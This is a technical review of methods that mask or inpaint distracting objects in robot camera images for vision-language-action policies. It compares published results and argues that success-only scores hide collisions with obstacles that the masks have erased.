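# Masking Distractors in Robot Vision and the Side Effects on Unselected Objects

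## How robots act from images, and why extra objects matter twice

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that turns camera images into robot movements. It receives an image of the scene, usually along with the robot's joint angles and gripper opening, and returns the next short stretch of motion. It then repeats the process with a new image. Engineers build such policies for work that traditional industrial robots do badly, such as picking up and putting down ordinary things in kitchens and offices that haven't been arranged for a robot. Those places are full of other objects, which cause trouble in two ways. An object can change what the policy does merely by appearing in the image, and it can also be in the arm's path.

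A common remedy for the appearance problem is to edit the image. Software deletes everything except the few objects the task needs, and the policy acts on what remains. The robot often completes more tasks this way, but the deleted objects are still on the table, and the arm has to move among them.

A robot is told to put a spoon on a towel. A fork lies beside the spoon, and a drinking glass stands between the spoon and the towel. The policy may grasp the fork by mistake because it looks similar to the spoon, though the fork doesn't block the arm. The glass looks nothing like a spoon, but the arm will knock it over if it carries the spoon straight to the towel. Editing the image to keep only the spoon, towel and gripper removes both the fork and the glass.

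### Learning from demonstrations

Older robot designs divide the job into stages. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect data, software estimates the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a planner finds a feasible motion. The robot's map can include the glass as a separate object, and the planner then routes the arm around it. A learned policy that turns images directly into movements merges these stages. It may have no map or separate planner, in which case the glass can influence the motion only through its pixels.

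Most such policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, while a computer records what the cameras showed and how the robot moved. The simplest method of learning from these recordings is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents as ordinary supervised learning: the recorded observation is the question and the demonstrator's action is the right answer. If o is an observation, a the action that followed it, and π the policy with adjustable parameters θ, a common version of the training chooses θ to minimise

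−Σ log π_θ(a | o),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. In words, the training adjusts the policy until the demonstrated movements become as probable as possible, given the images that preceded them.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this type that also takes a written instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to produce robot actions. The finished model computes π(A | I, ℓ, q), the distribution over a chunk of several future actions A, given the camera images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's own state q. Developers hope that a model already trained on many web images of spoons and forks will need fewer robot recordings to tell them apart.

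### Why a harmless fork can spoil the task

The training formula measures only agreement with recorded movements, so any pattern in the image that predicts those movements will lower the error. Suppose every demonstration took place on a bare table with one steel spoon and one towel. The rule "go to the spoon" fits the recordings perfectly, but "go to the long shiny thing" fits them equally well. If the demonstrator always laid the spoon in the same spot, "go to the left of the table" fits too. The recordings don't distinguish these rules, so training on them doesn't favor the one the designers intended. Once a fork is added to the table, the rules no longer specify the same movement.

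Researchers call this causal confusion. According to *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), the robot learns to decide from the surroundings as well as the target, and a mild change of scene then causes a drastic drop in performance. Training error does not reveal the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet. Mistakes also compound, since each movement changes the next image. In the experiments of *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a policy with a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinct object in view. By then the camera had lost sight of the target, and the policy could not recover.

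*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates this failure. The researchers trained a policy on 100 tidy demonstrations per task, in which a simulated arm put an object into a container. In tidy scenes, the policy succeeded in 98.5 percent of trials when the container's position was fixed and 99.7 percent when it varied. When the researchers added competing objects and containers, some of which matched the originals in colour or shape, success fell to 39.5 and 14.0 percent, respectively. On a physical arm, the same kind of policy went from 17 and 16 successes in 20 trials to none.

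The results by stage show that the policy could still grasp, lift and place objects, but often chose the wrong one. When three objects of the target's colour lay in the scene, it picked the right object in only 39.2 percent of trials. Once it had picked the right object, it lifted that object 93.8 percent of the time, and after a successful lift it placed the object correctly 95.5 percent of the time.

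Those competitors were designed to resemble the target, but ordinary clutter often disrupts a VLA too, despite its broader training. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) added everyday kitchen items that left the path to the goal unchanged, and a VLA's success rate fell from 100 to 60 percent. *Distracted Robot*, by Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), shows a simulated robot grasping a screwdriver instead of the target spoon. In their trials on a real arm, a single added object sometimes confused a VLA that they had tuned on scenes containing only the target objects.

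### Distractors and obstacles

A distractor is an object that the task does not need but whose appearance can change a particular policy's behaviour. An obstacle is an object that the robot, or whatever it carries, would hit on its usual path. Whether an object is an obstacle depends on geometry rather than appearance, because it must be in the swept volume, which is all the space that the arm, the gripper and the carried object pass through during the movement. The glass stands in the swept volume between the spoon and the towel, while the fork lies outside it.

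The same object can be both a distractor and an obstacle. A distracting fork is also an obstacle if it is so close to the spoon that the gripper's fingers push it aside, and a shiny glass that is in the way might also draw the gripper towards it. An object's role can also change with the scene. If the glass is moved to the back of the table, it is no longer an obstacle, even though it looks the same.

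The literature uses these words more loosely. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, uses "distractor" for any added object that is not the target, including those its designers deliberately place in the swept volume. Li and colleagues still make the underlying distinction, separating visual clutter from operational clutter and noting that objects in the path require active avoidance, which visual filtering cannot provide. *Distracted Robot* lists confusion and obstruction as separate harms and adds occlusion, where one object hides another from the camera. Editing the image does little for occlusion, because painting out the glass does not reveal the spoon behind it.

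### Segmentation, masking and inpainting

Developers can deal with the fork in two broad ways. They can record more demonstrations with forks and other clutter and retrain the policy, which takes time and, for a model with billions of parameters, a lot of computing. Or they can leave the policy as it is and remove the fork from its input.

Removal starts when a person, an object detector or a vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to mark the objects relevant to the task. These objects, here the spoon and the towel, form the chosen set. The software also keeps the robot's gripper visible. Every other physical object in the scene is an unselected object, whether or not it is in the way. Some systems choose more strictly than others. *LiLo-VLA* (2026), for instance, treats everything except the current step's object as a distractor, even objects that a later step will need.

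Next the software has to find the chosen objects in the image. It does this by segmentation, which means deciding which object each pixel belongs to. Current tools need only a few words to do this. *SAM 3* (2025), a model from Meta, takes a phrase such as "yellow school bus", outlines every matching object in an image or video, and follows each one from frame to frame. The result for each object is a mask, a grid the same size as the image, with 1 at the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere.

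Masking uses the stencils to replace the pixels of unselected objects before the policy receives the image. Let m be 1 wherever the picture should stay as it is and 0 wherever an unselected object appears. The policy then gets

o′ = m · o + (1 − m) · b,

where o is the original image and b is the filling. The simplest filling is plain black. Robots that perceive the scene as a cloud of 3D points can do the equivalent by dropping or replacing the points that belong to unselected objects.

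Covering a fork with a black patch can create a new problem, because no demonstration contained a black, fork-shaped area on the table. Hancock and colleagues point out that simple masking can make unrealistic images, which can confuse a policy that learned from real ones. Inpainting addresses this by filling the gap with generated background. An image model extends the surrounding wood grain over the place where the fork was, so the table looks bare, much as it did during training. Today's inpainting tools leave artefacts, but the result is usually closer to a real photograph than an image with a black patch is.

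With either filling, the formula gives both the fork and the glass m = 0 because both are outside the chosen set. The instruction names a spoon and a towel, so a system that defines "relevant" as "named in the task" masks the glass, even though its position determines which paths to the towel are safe. Erasing the fork from the image is what the designers intended, but erasing the glass removes the only evidence that a policy without a map could have used to steer around it.

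### Three scores for the same ten trials

Whether anyone notices the glass depends on the scoring. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. The collision rate is the share of trials with at least one counted contact or displacement; a trial with five bumps counts once. The collision-free success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task and no counted collision occurs. Li and colleagues call it the hard success rate, and *MANIGUARD* (2026), another safety benchmark, the safe success rate. For N trials, let G be 1 when the task succeeds and C be 1 when a collision occurs. Then

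success rate = (1/N) Σ G,

collision rate = (1/N) Σ C,

collision-free success rate = (1/N) Σ G(1 − C).

Suppose the robot attempts the spoon task ten times with fork and glass masked out. These trials are invented.

| Outcome | Trials | Success | Collision | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel, glass standing | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Spoon on towel, glass knocked over | 3 | yes | yes | no |
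| Spoon dropped, glass standing | 1 | no | no | no |
| Spoon dropped, glass knocked over | 1 | no | yes | no |

The success rate is 8 out of 10, the collision rate is 4 out of 10, and the collision-free success rate is 5 out of 10. The last figure has to be counted separately, because 8 successes and 4 collisions could mean 4, 5 or 6 collision-free successes, depending on how many of the trials with collisions also succeeded.

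The three toppled glasses in successful trials are side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not call for and the score does not penalise. Many other benchmarks have this gap. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined BEHAVIOR-1K, a large collection of simulated household chores, and found that its goals cover only the final states of the target objects, so a robot loses no points for dropping the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables.

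Studies define collisions differently, so their collision figures are comparable only where the definitions agree. *Distracted Robot* counts any contact with a distractor. Li and colleagues count a collision only when a non-target object moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or when the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. A brush against the glass would count under the first rule but not the second. The looser rule has some justification, since a robot fetching something from a bed can touch the mattress without harming anything. Definitions of success vary too, and *RLMM-Flow* (2026) does not count a trial as successful if it includes any collision.

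The ten trials need to be compared with the same ten scenes without masking. If the unmasked policy grasps the fork in five scenes and carries the spoon around the glass in the other five, its success rate and its collision-free success rate are both 5 out of 10. Masking then raises successes from 5 to 8 but adds no collision-free successes, and the robot knocks over the glass in four trials. Alternatively, the unmasked policy may never have learned to avoid anything, perhaps because its demonstrations contained no obstacles. If it knocks over the glass in three of its five successes, masking raises collision-free successes from 2 to 5, and the policy had no avoidance to lose. The masked robot behaves identically in both cases, so its scores alone cannot show whether the mask did harm. We still need to establish when removing the fork's influence also stops the policy from avoiding the glass.

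## The case for showing the policy only the chosen objects

Filtering a robot's view by its instruction predates today's VLAs. In *Pay attention!*, Abolghasemi, Mazaheri and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to concentrate on the object named in a command. When a person interfered, for example by snatching the object away or waving a hand over the table, the policy succeeded in 57 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for a policy without this attention. When the researchers reconstructed images from the policy's internal encoding, the hand and a paper gorilla were missing, but the bowl the robot was pushing remained.

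That policy still received the whole camera image and had to learn what to ignore. In full masking, software cuts out the chosen objects and the gripper and places them on a fixed artificial background, so the image the policy receives doesn't show the table, the wall or any unselected object. The aim is to make every new scene look like the training scene.

### One view for every scene

Full masking uses the same formula as before, o′ = m · o + (1 − m) · b, but the mask m is 1 only on the chosen objects and the gripper, and the filling b is the same artificial background in every scene.

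One photograph might show a spoon and a towel on a laboratory table, and another the same spoon and towel on a crowded kitchen counter. If the spoon, towel and gripper cover the same pixels and look the same in both, then m · o is identical, and b is identical by design. The policy therefore receives the same image both times and computes the same distribution over movements, no matter how many forks are on the counter.

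More training data can't give that guarantee. A policy trained on demonstrations with forks in the scene may still fail when a ladle appears, whereas full masking turns both into background. Full masking also doesn't require the developer to know which objects would disturb the policy. BYOVLA, the system by Hancock and colleagues, has to determine this before it removes anything.

Masking also requires no new demonstrations. The developer applies the same edit to the old recordings and trains the policy on the results. This deals with the problem of the unfamiliar black patch, because every training image contains the artificial background.

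In practice, the two images match only approximately, because segmentation makes mistakes, a kitchen lamp changes the colour of the spoon, and a camera in a slightly different place shifts everything. In principle, they would also match if a glass stood between the spoon and the towel on the counter, which is why critics object that full masking prevents the policy from detecting obstacles.

### Building the view

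*Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) follows this recipe closely. ARRO first finds the chosen objects in the opening frame of an episode. It passes the names of the more complex objects to Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text instead of a fixed list of categories and returns a box around each object. For the gripper fingers and simple objects, a segmentation model divides the frame into regions, software prints a number on each, and a vision-language model (GPT-4o) picks the regions relevant to the task by number. SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, outlines everything selected and tracks the outlines from frame to frame. ARRO then merges the outlines into the mask m and applies the formula to each new frame. The background b is a fixed grid, or plain black in a version built for comparison. The gripper is the only part of the robot that stays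 visible.

The researchers tried this on four tasks with a real arm, using 90 demonstrations per task and ten trials per condition. In one task, the robot drops a cube into a box and closes the lid. They trained Diffusion Policy, a visuomotor policy that refines random numbers into a movement, on each kind of image. In altered scenes, the unmasked version did poorly, the black version did better and the grid version did best. With so few trials, though, one lucky grasp changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

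A simulated test with a different robot arm gives firmer figures. The researchers trained policies on an FR3 arm, then ran 100 trials on that arm and 100 on a UR5e, which is made by another company. OpenVLA in the table is an openly released VLA.

| Policy | View | Success on FR3 | Success on UR5e | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | unmasked | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | black | 15% | 12% | 80% |
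| Diffusion Policy | grid | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| OpenVLA | unmasked | 14% | 4% | 29% |
| OpenVLA | black | 50% | 36% | 72% |
| OpenVLA | grid | 51% | 41% | 80% |

The mask hides most of the robot, so swapping the arm hardly changes the image. Diffusion Policy's commands also helped, because they specified gripper positions in space, which mean the same thing on both arms. Joint angles would not have carried over, even with a mask.

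In the last column, Diffusion Policy on black retained 80 percent of its success, but its success rate was low to begin with, falling from 15 percent to 12. The grid result is more impressive because the policy worked nearly every time on an arm that had never appeared in its training.

Blacking out the surroundings cut the policy's success from 95 percent to 15, even on its training arm in its training scene, which also helps explain why the grid works better than black. Mirjalili and colleagues think that black masking probably removes useful cues along with the harmful ones. A real table's edges and texture give the policy fixed points for judging where the cube and the gripper are. Black masking removes those points, and the grid replaces them with ones that are the same in every scene. OpenVLA did about equally well on either background, so the grid may be necessary only for smaller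 policies without OpenVLA's broad earlier training.

Masking also lowered OpenVLA's success rate in familiar surroundings. In ten real cube-picking trials with the scene unchanged, it succeeded six times on ordinary images and four times on either kind of masked image. That is too few trials to support a firm conclusion, but it's a reminder that masking can remove something the policy was using.

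ARRO also does little about changes in how the chosen objects look. The researchers took policies trained on real camera images and ran them in a simulated copy of the scene. With the grid, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 0 to 22 percent, but Octo, another generalist policy, reached only 2 percent and Diffusion Policy stayed at 0. ARRO leaves the pixels of the cube and gripper unchanged, so differences in how a simulator draws them still reach the policy, as do changes in lighting and reflections in a real room.

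### Taking the choice of object away from the policy

In the experiment by Chavan and colleagues, the policy could lift and place objects well but often picked the wrong one. Full masking directly addresses this problem because, if only one object is visible, the policy can't confuse it with another.

Mirjalili and colleagues show this with an instruction to push whichever blue cube is farther from a yellow one. A vision-language model identifies that cube, and ARRO keeps only that cube and the gripper in the policy's input. The policy doesn't have to interpret "farther", and it doesn't see the yellow cube used for the comparison. The robot handled instructions using "closer", "farther", "left" and "right" without further training.

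The researchers got a similar result with π0, a VLA that used a side camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. The command was to pick up the green cube, and they added a red block. On ordinary images π0 succeeded in 30 percent of trials, often ignoring the colour and grasping the red block. Black masking raised this to 70 percent and ARRO to 90. They masked both camera views, always using plain black in the wrist view, where the surroundings change as the arm moves. Ordinary clutter was less of a problem for π0, and they had to add much more of it before the unmasked policy failed. This suggests that stronger policies gain less from masking, at least when no other object looks like the target.

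Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of trials in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*. They recorded 2,000 demonstrations of a robot putting groceries into a bin, each with a single item on the table, and then asked the robot for one item among many. Their system, OBEYED-VLA, prepares the images in two stages.

The first stage, object grounding, selects what to keep:

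1. A segmentation network outlines the objects in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, reads the instruction and lists the objects it involves, such as the ketchup bottle and the bin.
3. Software prints a number on each outlined object in the fixed camera's image, and the model picks the numbers that match its list.
4. The wrist camera films things from above and at odd angles, which makes them hard to recognise. The model therefore gets cut-out pictures of the chosen objects from the fixed camera and looks for the same objects in the wrist view.

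The second stage, geometry grounding, replaces colour with shape. A network estimates how far away each pixel is, and the system keeps these distances only for the chosen objects and displays them in false colours. The ketchup bottle's label disappears, but its outline and curvature remain. Vo and colleagues converted the old demonstrations in the same way and fine-tuned π0 on them.

The masked π0 put the right item in the bin in 93.8 percent of trials with no distractors, 92.7 percent with one, 85.0 percent with four and 79.2 percent with seven. The unmasked VLAs, fine-tuned on the same recordings, all succeeded in at least 80 percent of trials when the target was alone, but fell below 10 percent as the number of distractors grew.

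The researchers then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. With four distractors, π0 succeeded in 5 percent of trials on ordinary images. Masking each camera's image separately, with colour left in, raised this to 71 percent. Matching the objects between cameras raised it to 83 percent, and switching from colour to depth added two more points. Depth helped more when the target and distractors were all items missing from the demonstrations, raising success from 70 to 78 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the other groceries from the images, as advocates of full masking would predict.

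Masking also usually kept the robot from grasping things that nobody had asked for. When the instruction named an item that wasn't on the table, the masked policies left the wrong item alone in about 95 percent of trials. The best unmasked model did so in about 40 percent, and the others in 10 to 15 percent.

The unmasked policies were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because none of their fine-tuning demonstrations contained clutter, so the results don't show that masking beats training on cluttered tables. Vo and colleagues would answer that masking is attractive because nobody has to set up and record demonstrations on cluttered tables. Masking does add computing time. One step of π0 took 0.15 seconds alone and 0.78 seconds with all the preparation. The researchers then estimated depth in parallel and reused old selections while the same objects stayed in view. A whole trial took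 29.8 seconds on average, compared with 26.5 for plain π0.

### Finding the right pixels in clutter

All of this depends on the mask being right. If the software selects the wrong bottle, the policy gets a clean, plausible image for the wrong task.

*PEEK* tested ARRO's type of mask on two robots and found it unreliable. On one, the detector often left irrelevant objects in the image. On the other, it often failed to identify the correct objects in clutter and almost never found the gripper. The test may be a little hard on ARRO, because *PEEK* describes its version as using Grounding DINO for the gripper as well as the objects. ARRO's developers instead had a vision-language model pick out the gripper's fingers, which they gave a clearly visible colour to make them easy to segment, though a method meant for messy rooms should work without that colouring.

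PEEK replaces the detector with a vision-language model trained to pick out the parts of an image that matter. The training needs many examples, which the researchers generated automatically from existing robot videos. Software lays a grid of points over each video and tracks where every point goes. It discards points that move less than 5 percent of the image size and treats the rest, which lie on the robot or on things the robot moved, as relevant. It also includes the places where these points end up, so that an object's destination is visible before the object gets there. The software splits each video at the moments when the robot handles something, so that each stage of the task has its own set of points, and it records the gripper's path across the image.

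Zhang and colleagues labelled 148,000 robot recordings from 21 datasets this way and used them to fine-tune a model with 3 billion parameters. The model takes an image and an instruction and outputs two lists of coordinates, one for the mask and one for the path the gripper should take. Software then blacks out the image except for a square around each mask point, with sides 8 percent as long as the image's, and draws the path on top as a line that goes from dark to light red. The model takes 4 to 6 seconds to answer, so the robot reuses each answer for 25 to 32 steps.

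If the demonstrator carried the spoon around the glass on the way to the towel, the glass never moved, so the software discarded its points under the labelling rule. The model therefore learns to hide the obstacles that people successfully avoided. It could still learn from the demonstrations to bend the red line around a glass, because it uses the complete image when it draws the path, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

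PEEK tested task success over 535 real trials. One robot had to stack cubes on a real table using a policy trained only on simulated stacking. Without a path or mask, the policy almost never worked. With a path drawn by an earlier system, HAMSTER, but no mask, it stacked the cubes in 65 percent of trials on a plain table and in none with clutter. With PEEK's path and mask, it succeeded in 65 percent of trials on the plain table and 60 percent in clutter. This is good evidence that the mask in particular helps, although each clutter figure is based on only 20 trials.

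The headline figure from these experiments is a 41.4-fold improvement, from less than 2 percent to roughly 63 percent, but almost any working system would show a large multiple over a baseline that low. The gains for policies that already worked are more informative. On the second robot, π0's success rate rose from 20 to 49 percent across all tasks and from 20 to 40 percent in clutter, where it went from three successes in 15 trials to six. In a separate simulation that tested each half of the method, the policy stacked cubes in 33.5 percent of trials unaided, 52.8 percent with the path alone, 65.6 percent with the mask alone and 73.6 percent with both.

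Better selection doesn't prevent every failure. Vo and colleagues describe a trial in which a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard the robot was supposed to fetch. The segmentation network merged the two bottles into one, so the policy received a distorted target and the gripper ran into the mustard. The wrist camera had a clear view of the mustard, but the policy had no way to give more weight to one camera than the other.

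Another weakness is that ARRO chooses its objects in the first frame and assumes that everything relevant is already in view. If someone puts down a cup halfway through the task, it stays invisible to the policy unless the developer arranges for the vision-language model to run again. PEEK updates its selection at regular intervals, but it selects only things relevant to the task.

### Filtering during training only

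A robot that depends on a mask at every step also depends on the software that draws it. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of masks without using them when the robot is running. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, in robotics usually the next frames of video. Lou and colleagues argue that predicting every pixel takes up the network's capacity with shadows, reflections and tablecloths, so their model predicts future masks instead.

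In the first stage of training, the network receives four ordinary camera frames and an instruction, and must predict a simplified picture of the next moments. The picture shows the robot and the objects it handles as flat patches of colour and leaves out everything else. Separate software draws the correct pictures in advance. In the second stage, the researchers attach a part that produces movements from the network's internal features, and they train the whole system on demonstrated actions. After training, the robot needs only normal camera images, not masks, according to the plain-language summary in *Predicting What Matters*, the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference.

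The image that the policy receives still includes the glass, so this isn't masking in the sense used for the other systems. The first stage does little to train the network to represent a glass that nobody handles. The second stage could restore some of that information if the glass helped to predict the demonstrators' movements. The researchers didn't test whether this happens.

On four real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 20 trials each, the Mask World Model succeeded in 67.5 percent of trials. π0 succeeded in 38.8 percent, and GE-ACT, which is built on a model that predicts ordinary video, in 23.8 percent. When the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or the colour of the objects, average success fell to 42.1 percent for the Mask World Model, 19.2 percent for π0 and 12.5 percent for GE-ACT. Changing the tablecloth had the largest effect, reducing the Mask World Model's success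 to 27.5 percent, whereas ARRO was almost unaffected when the arm changed. Learning to disregard the background evidently gives weaker protection than removing it, though the tasks and robots were different. Nobody added distracting objects in these tests, so they provide little evidence about the fork.

The simulated results are also strong, with 98.3 percent on LIBERO, a widely used set of manipulation tasks, and 68.3 percent on a harder set called RLBench, where the best competitor had 50.0. It is less clear that the masks are responsible for these results. Lou and colleagues also built simpler versions to compare mask prediction with video prediction. When the robot's movements came from the predicted pictures, masks raised average success on LIBERO from 67.5 to 81.0 percent. When the movements came from internal features, as they do in the full system, the listed results average 91.9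 percent for video and 91.8 for masks. The paper's text gives 87.3 for the video version and describes a gain, but the scores for the individual task groups don't support that number.

### What stayed visible and what nobody counted

Success rates carry the whole case so far. The next table shows how far the same experiments can speak to the glass.

| Study | What the policy could see | Wrist camera | Objects deliberately put in the arm's way | Collisions counted |
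|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Whole image, with training that favours the named object | None | None reported | No |
| Mirjalili and colleagues, ARRO | Gripper and chosen objects | Masked for π0; the other policies had none | None reported | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, PEEK | Squares around the robot, the handled object and its destination | None described | None reported | No |
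| Vo and colleagues, OBEYED-VLA | Chosen objects, as depth | Masked | None; distractors placed at random | No |
| Lou and colleagues, Mask World Model | Whole image | Unmasked | None; only appearance changed | No |

A robot with a masked fixed camera and an unmasked wrist camera might still detect a glass as the gripper approached it. Both systems that masked the wrist view also masked the fixed view, so their robots had no unedited view. The developers had good reason to mask both, since a distractor can mislead the policy through either camera.

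Because the distractors in Vo and colleagues' trials were placed randomly, some probably stood in the arm's way, particularly when there were seven on the table. A trial in which the robot knocked over the mayonnaise and then delivered the mustard would count as a success. How often this happened is unknown. In their analysis of failures, Vo and colleagues mention the gripper hitting the item it was trying to grasp, but they don't discuss the items around it.

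Some of the missing counts could favor masking. Vo and colleagues list collisions and grasping the wrong object among the typical failures of unmasked VLAs in clutter. A robot that reaches for the wrong bottle will hit others on the way, and masking prevents many of these mistaken reaches. It could therefore lower the overall collision rate even though it hides every obstacle.

Advocates can also defend masking by pointing to the training data. All 2,000 of Vo and colleagues' main demonstrations showed one item and a bin, with no other groceries to steer around. Fine-tuning on them could not have taught π0 to steer around a jar, so the mask removed no skill learned from them. π0 might have learned some avoidance from its earlier training on other robots' data, but the experiments can't show whether it did. The researchers name collision avoidance as a natural next use for the depth information,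 which they currently delete everywhere except on the chosen objects.

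## The case for removing only the objects that disturb the policy

Full masking changes nearly every pixel of an image to remove a few forks, and ARRO's black background showed how much this can lower a policy's performance, even in its training scene. Other researchers therefore look for the smallest edit that works. They erase only the objects that disturb the policy and leave the table, the wall and as much of the clutter as possible unchanged.

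Selective editing suits a VLA that nobody intends to retrain. The model was trained on images of real, cluttered kitchens, so a heavily edited image may be less familiar to it than a cluttered one. Selective editing also removes only the objects the software picks, so a glass that the software overlooks stays in the image. Full masking would hide that glass from the policy, because it keeps only the objects the software picks.

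### Measuring how much each object matters

The approach began with BYOVLA (short for "bring your own VLA"), by Hancock and colleagues. It works with a finished VLA and doesn't need access to the model's weights. It decides what to erase in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the opening image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects that are irrelevant to the task.
2. A segmentation model outlines each listed object.
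3. Software blurs one of these objects at a time and runs the policy on both the original and the blurred image.
4. If the predicted movement changes by more than about 2 millimetres, an inpainting tool removes the object from the image. Otherwise the object stays.

The third step is the sensitivity probe. Let o be the original image, r the region being tested, a the movements predicted from the original and ã those predicted from the blurred version. The policy predicts T movements at a time, and the software draws K such predictions from each image. The score is

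Δ(o, r) = (1 / KT) Σₖ Σₜ √( Σᵢ wᵢ (aₖₜᵢ − ãₖₜᵢ)² ),

where i runs over the seven numbers that describe a movement: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The weights w determine which of these count. Hancock and colleagues set them to 1 for position and 0 for the rest, because rotation and gripper commands mattered little from the robot's starting pose. The square root is then simply the distance between where the gripper would go with the object sharp and where it would go with the object blurred. Averaging over all the predictions gives the score.

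Suppose the policy's next movement towards the spoon is 8 millimetres forward and 6 to the left, where the fork lies. When the fork is blurred, the movement becomes 10 millimetres straight ahead. The two end points are √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3, millimetres apart. This is well over the threshold, so the fork is removed.

Octo generates its movements partly at random, so the researchers drew five predictions from each image. Two predictions from the same image differ slightly, and averaging doesn't cancel these differences because distances are never negative. Every Octo score therefore includes some noise, and the threshold has to be above it. OpenVLA always gives the same prediction for the same image, so one was enough.

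To choose the threshold, the researchers blurred irrelevant objects in the opening images of 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot recordings. A quarter of the scores were above roughly 5 millimetres. After a few trials in their own toy kitchen, they lowered the threshold from that figure to 2 millimetres. They acknowledge that a new setting needs a few such trials to get good results, and suggest statistical methods for choosing the threshold as future work.

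### What selective removal achieved

In the first test, Octo had to put a carrot on a yellow plate. It succeeded in 67 percent of trials in a tidy kitchen. Adding an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a green cup and a donut cut that by 40 percentage points. Octo's success rate returned to its tidy-kitchen level with BYOVLA, but not with a version that skipped the probe and erased everything on GPT-4o's list.

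In one pair of trials, BYOVLA erased the towel, the orange and the donut but kept the knife and cup, and the robot put the carrot on the plate. The version without the probe erased all five objects, and the robot failed. Hancock and colleagues think this is because Octo's training images often contained stray objects, so a few harmless ones don't disrupt it, whereas each inpainted patch adds something unfamiliar.

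The probe also did better than GradCAM, an established method that uses a network's internal signals to estimate which parts of an image influence its output. GradCAM missed most of the objects that affected Octo. When the researchers changed the colour of the kitchen tiles instead of adding objects, recolouring the background with a similar procedure raised Octo's success by about 25 points.

The second test weakens the argument for selectivity. OpenVLA had to put an eggplant in a pot, and clutter lowered its success rate by 40 points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, but so did the version that erased all the distractors. OpenVLA's training data also included BridgeData V2, so familiarity with clutter can't fully explain Octo's result. The evidence that selective removal beats complete removal comes from one policy on one carrot task, with 30 trials per method, compared with 15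 in the OpenVLA test.

BYOVLA is also limited by its speed. Outlining, probing and inpainting took about 2 seconds with Octo, which otherwise produces 13 predictions a second, and the call to GPT-4o took up to 3 seconds more. BYOVLA is practical mainly because the researchers ran the slow steps once, at the start of each trial. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a safety survey, describes BYOVLA as adding no reasoning overhead despite these delays. It also groups BYOVLA with runtime monitors, although BYOVLA doesn't watch for collisions.

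### Erasing look-alikes

Concept-Gated Visual Distillation (CGVD), a system from March 2026, is also selective, but it chooses what to remove without testing how the policy reacts. It sorts objects into a safe set, which must stay visible, and a distractor set, which it removes. For "put the spoon on the towel", the safe set contains the spoon, the towel and the robot, while the distractor set might contain a fork and a spatula. CGVD leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

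The main danger is confusing the two sets. SAM 3, which finds the objects, may return a spatula when the software searches for a spoon. CGVD therefore searches for each candidate under the competing names as well and calculates a genuineness score:

genuineness = confidence as the target − confidence as a distractor.

If the spatula scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and CGVD rejects it as the target. A real spoon should score higher as a spoon than as a spatula, so its difference should be positive. CGVD then uses position to settle cases that remain ambiguous.

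CGVD then subtracts the safe mask from the distractor mask. If d is 1 on distractors and s is 1 on safe objects, the area to erase is d · (1 − s). A pixel in both masks, perhaps because the outlines of the fork and spoon overlap, stays visible. The subtraction also keeps the robot's arm visible when it passes in front of an erased object.

Finally, an inpainting network called LaMa fills the erased areas, and CGVD stores the resulting clean picture of the scene. At each later step, CGVD copies the stored background over the distractors and takes the rest of the image from the live camera. The initial work takes 4.9 seconds. After that, one step with π0 takes 0.42 seconds instead of 0.32.

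In a simulated spoon task with 18 distractors that resembled the target, π0 succeeded 43.0 percent of the time on ordinary images and 77.5 percent with CGVD over 200 episodes. CGVD was also tested with its parts removed one at a time.

| Version | Success with 18 similar distractors |
|---|---|
| π0 on ordinary images | 43.0% |
| CGVD, complete | 77.5% |
| CGVD without protection for the robot | 73.0% |
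| CGVD without the checks on the target | 65.0% |
| CGVD with gaps filled in an average colour | 56.5% |

Without the checks on the target, CGVD sometimes erased the real spoon. Filling with the average colour reduced performance the most, which supports the view that an unnatural edit can itself be a distraction. Yet with so many look-alikes on the table, this fill still did 13.5 points better than leaving the images unedited. Removing the protection for the robot lowered performance by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

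CGVD also helped with instructions that identify an object by its attributes. As the number of distractors rose from zero to four, the unaided policy's success rate fell from 85 to 57 percent. With CGVD, the policy succeeded in 73 percent of trials with four distractors. CGVD's results were uneven, though, with an unexplained dip with one distractor present.

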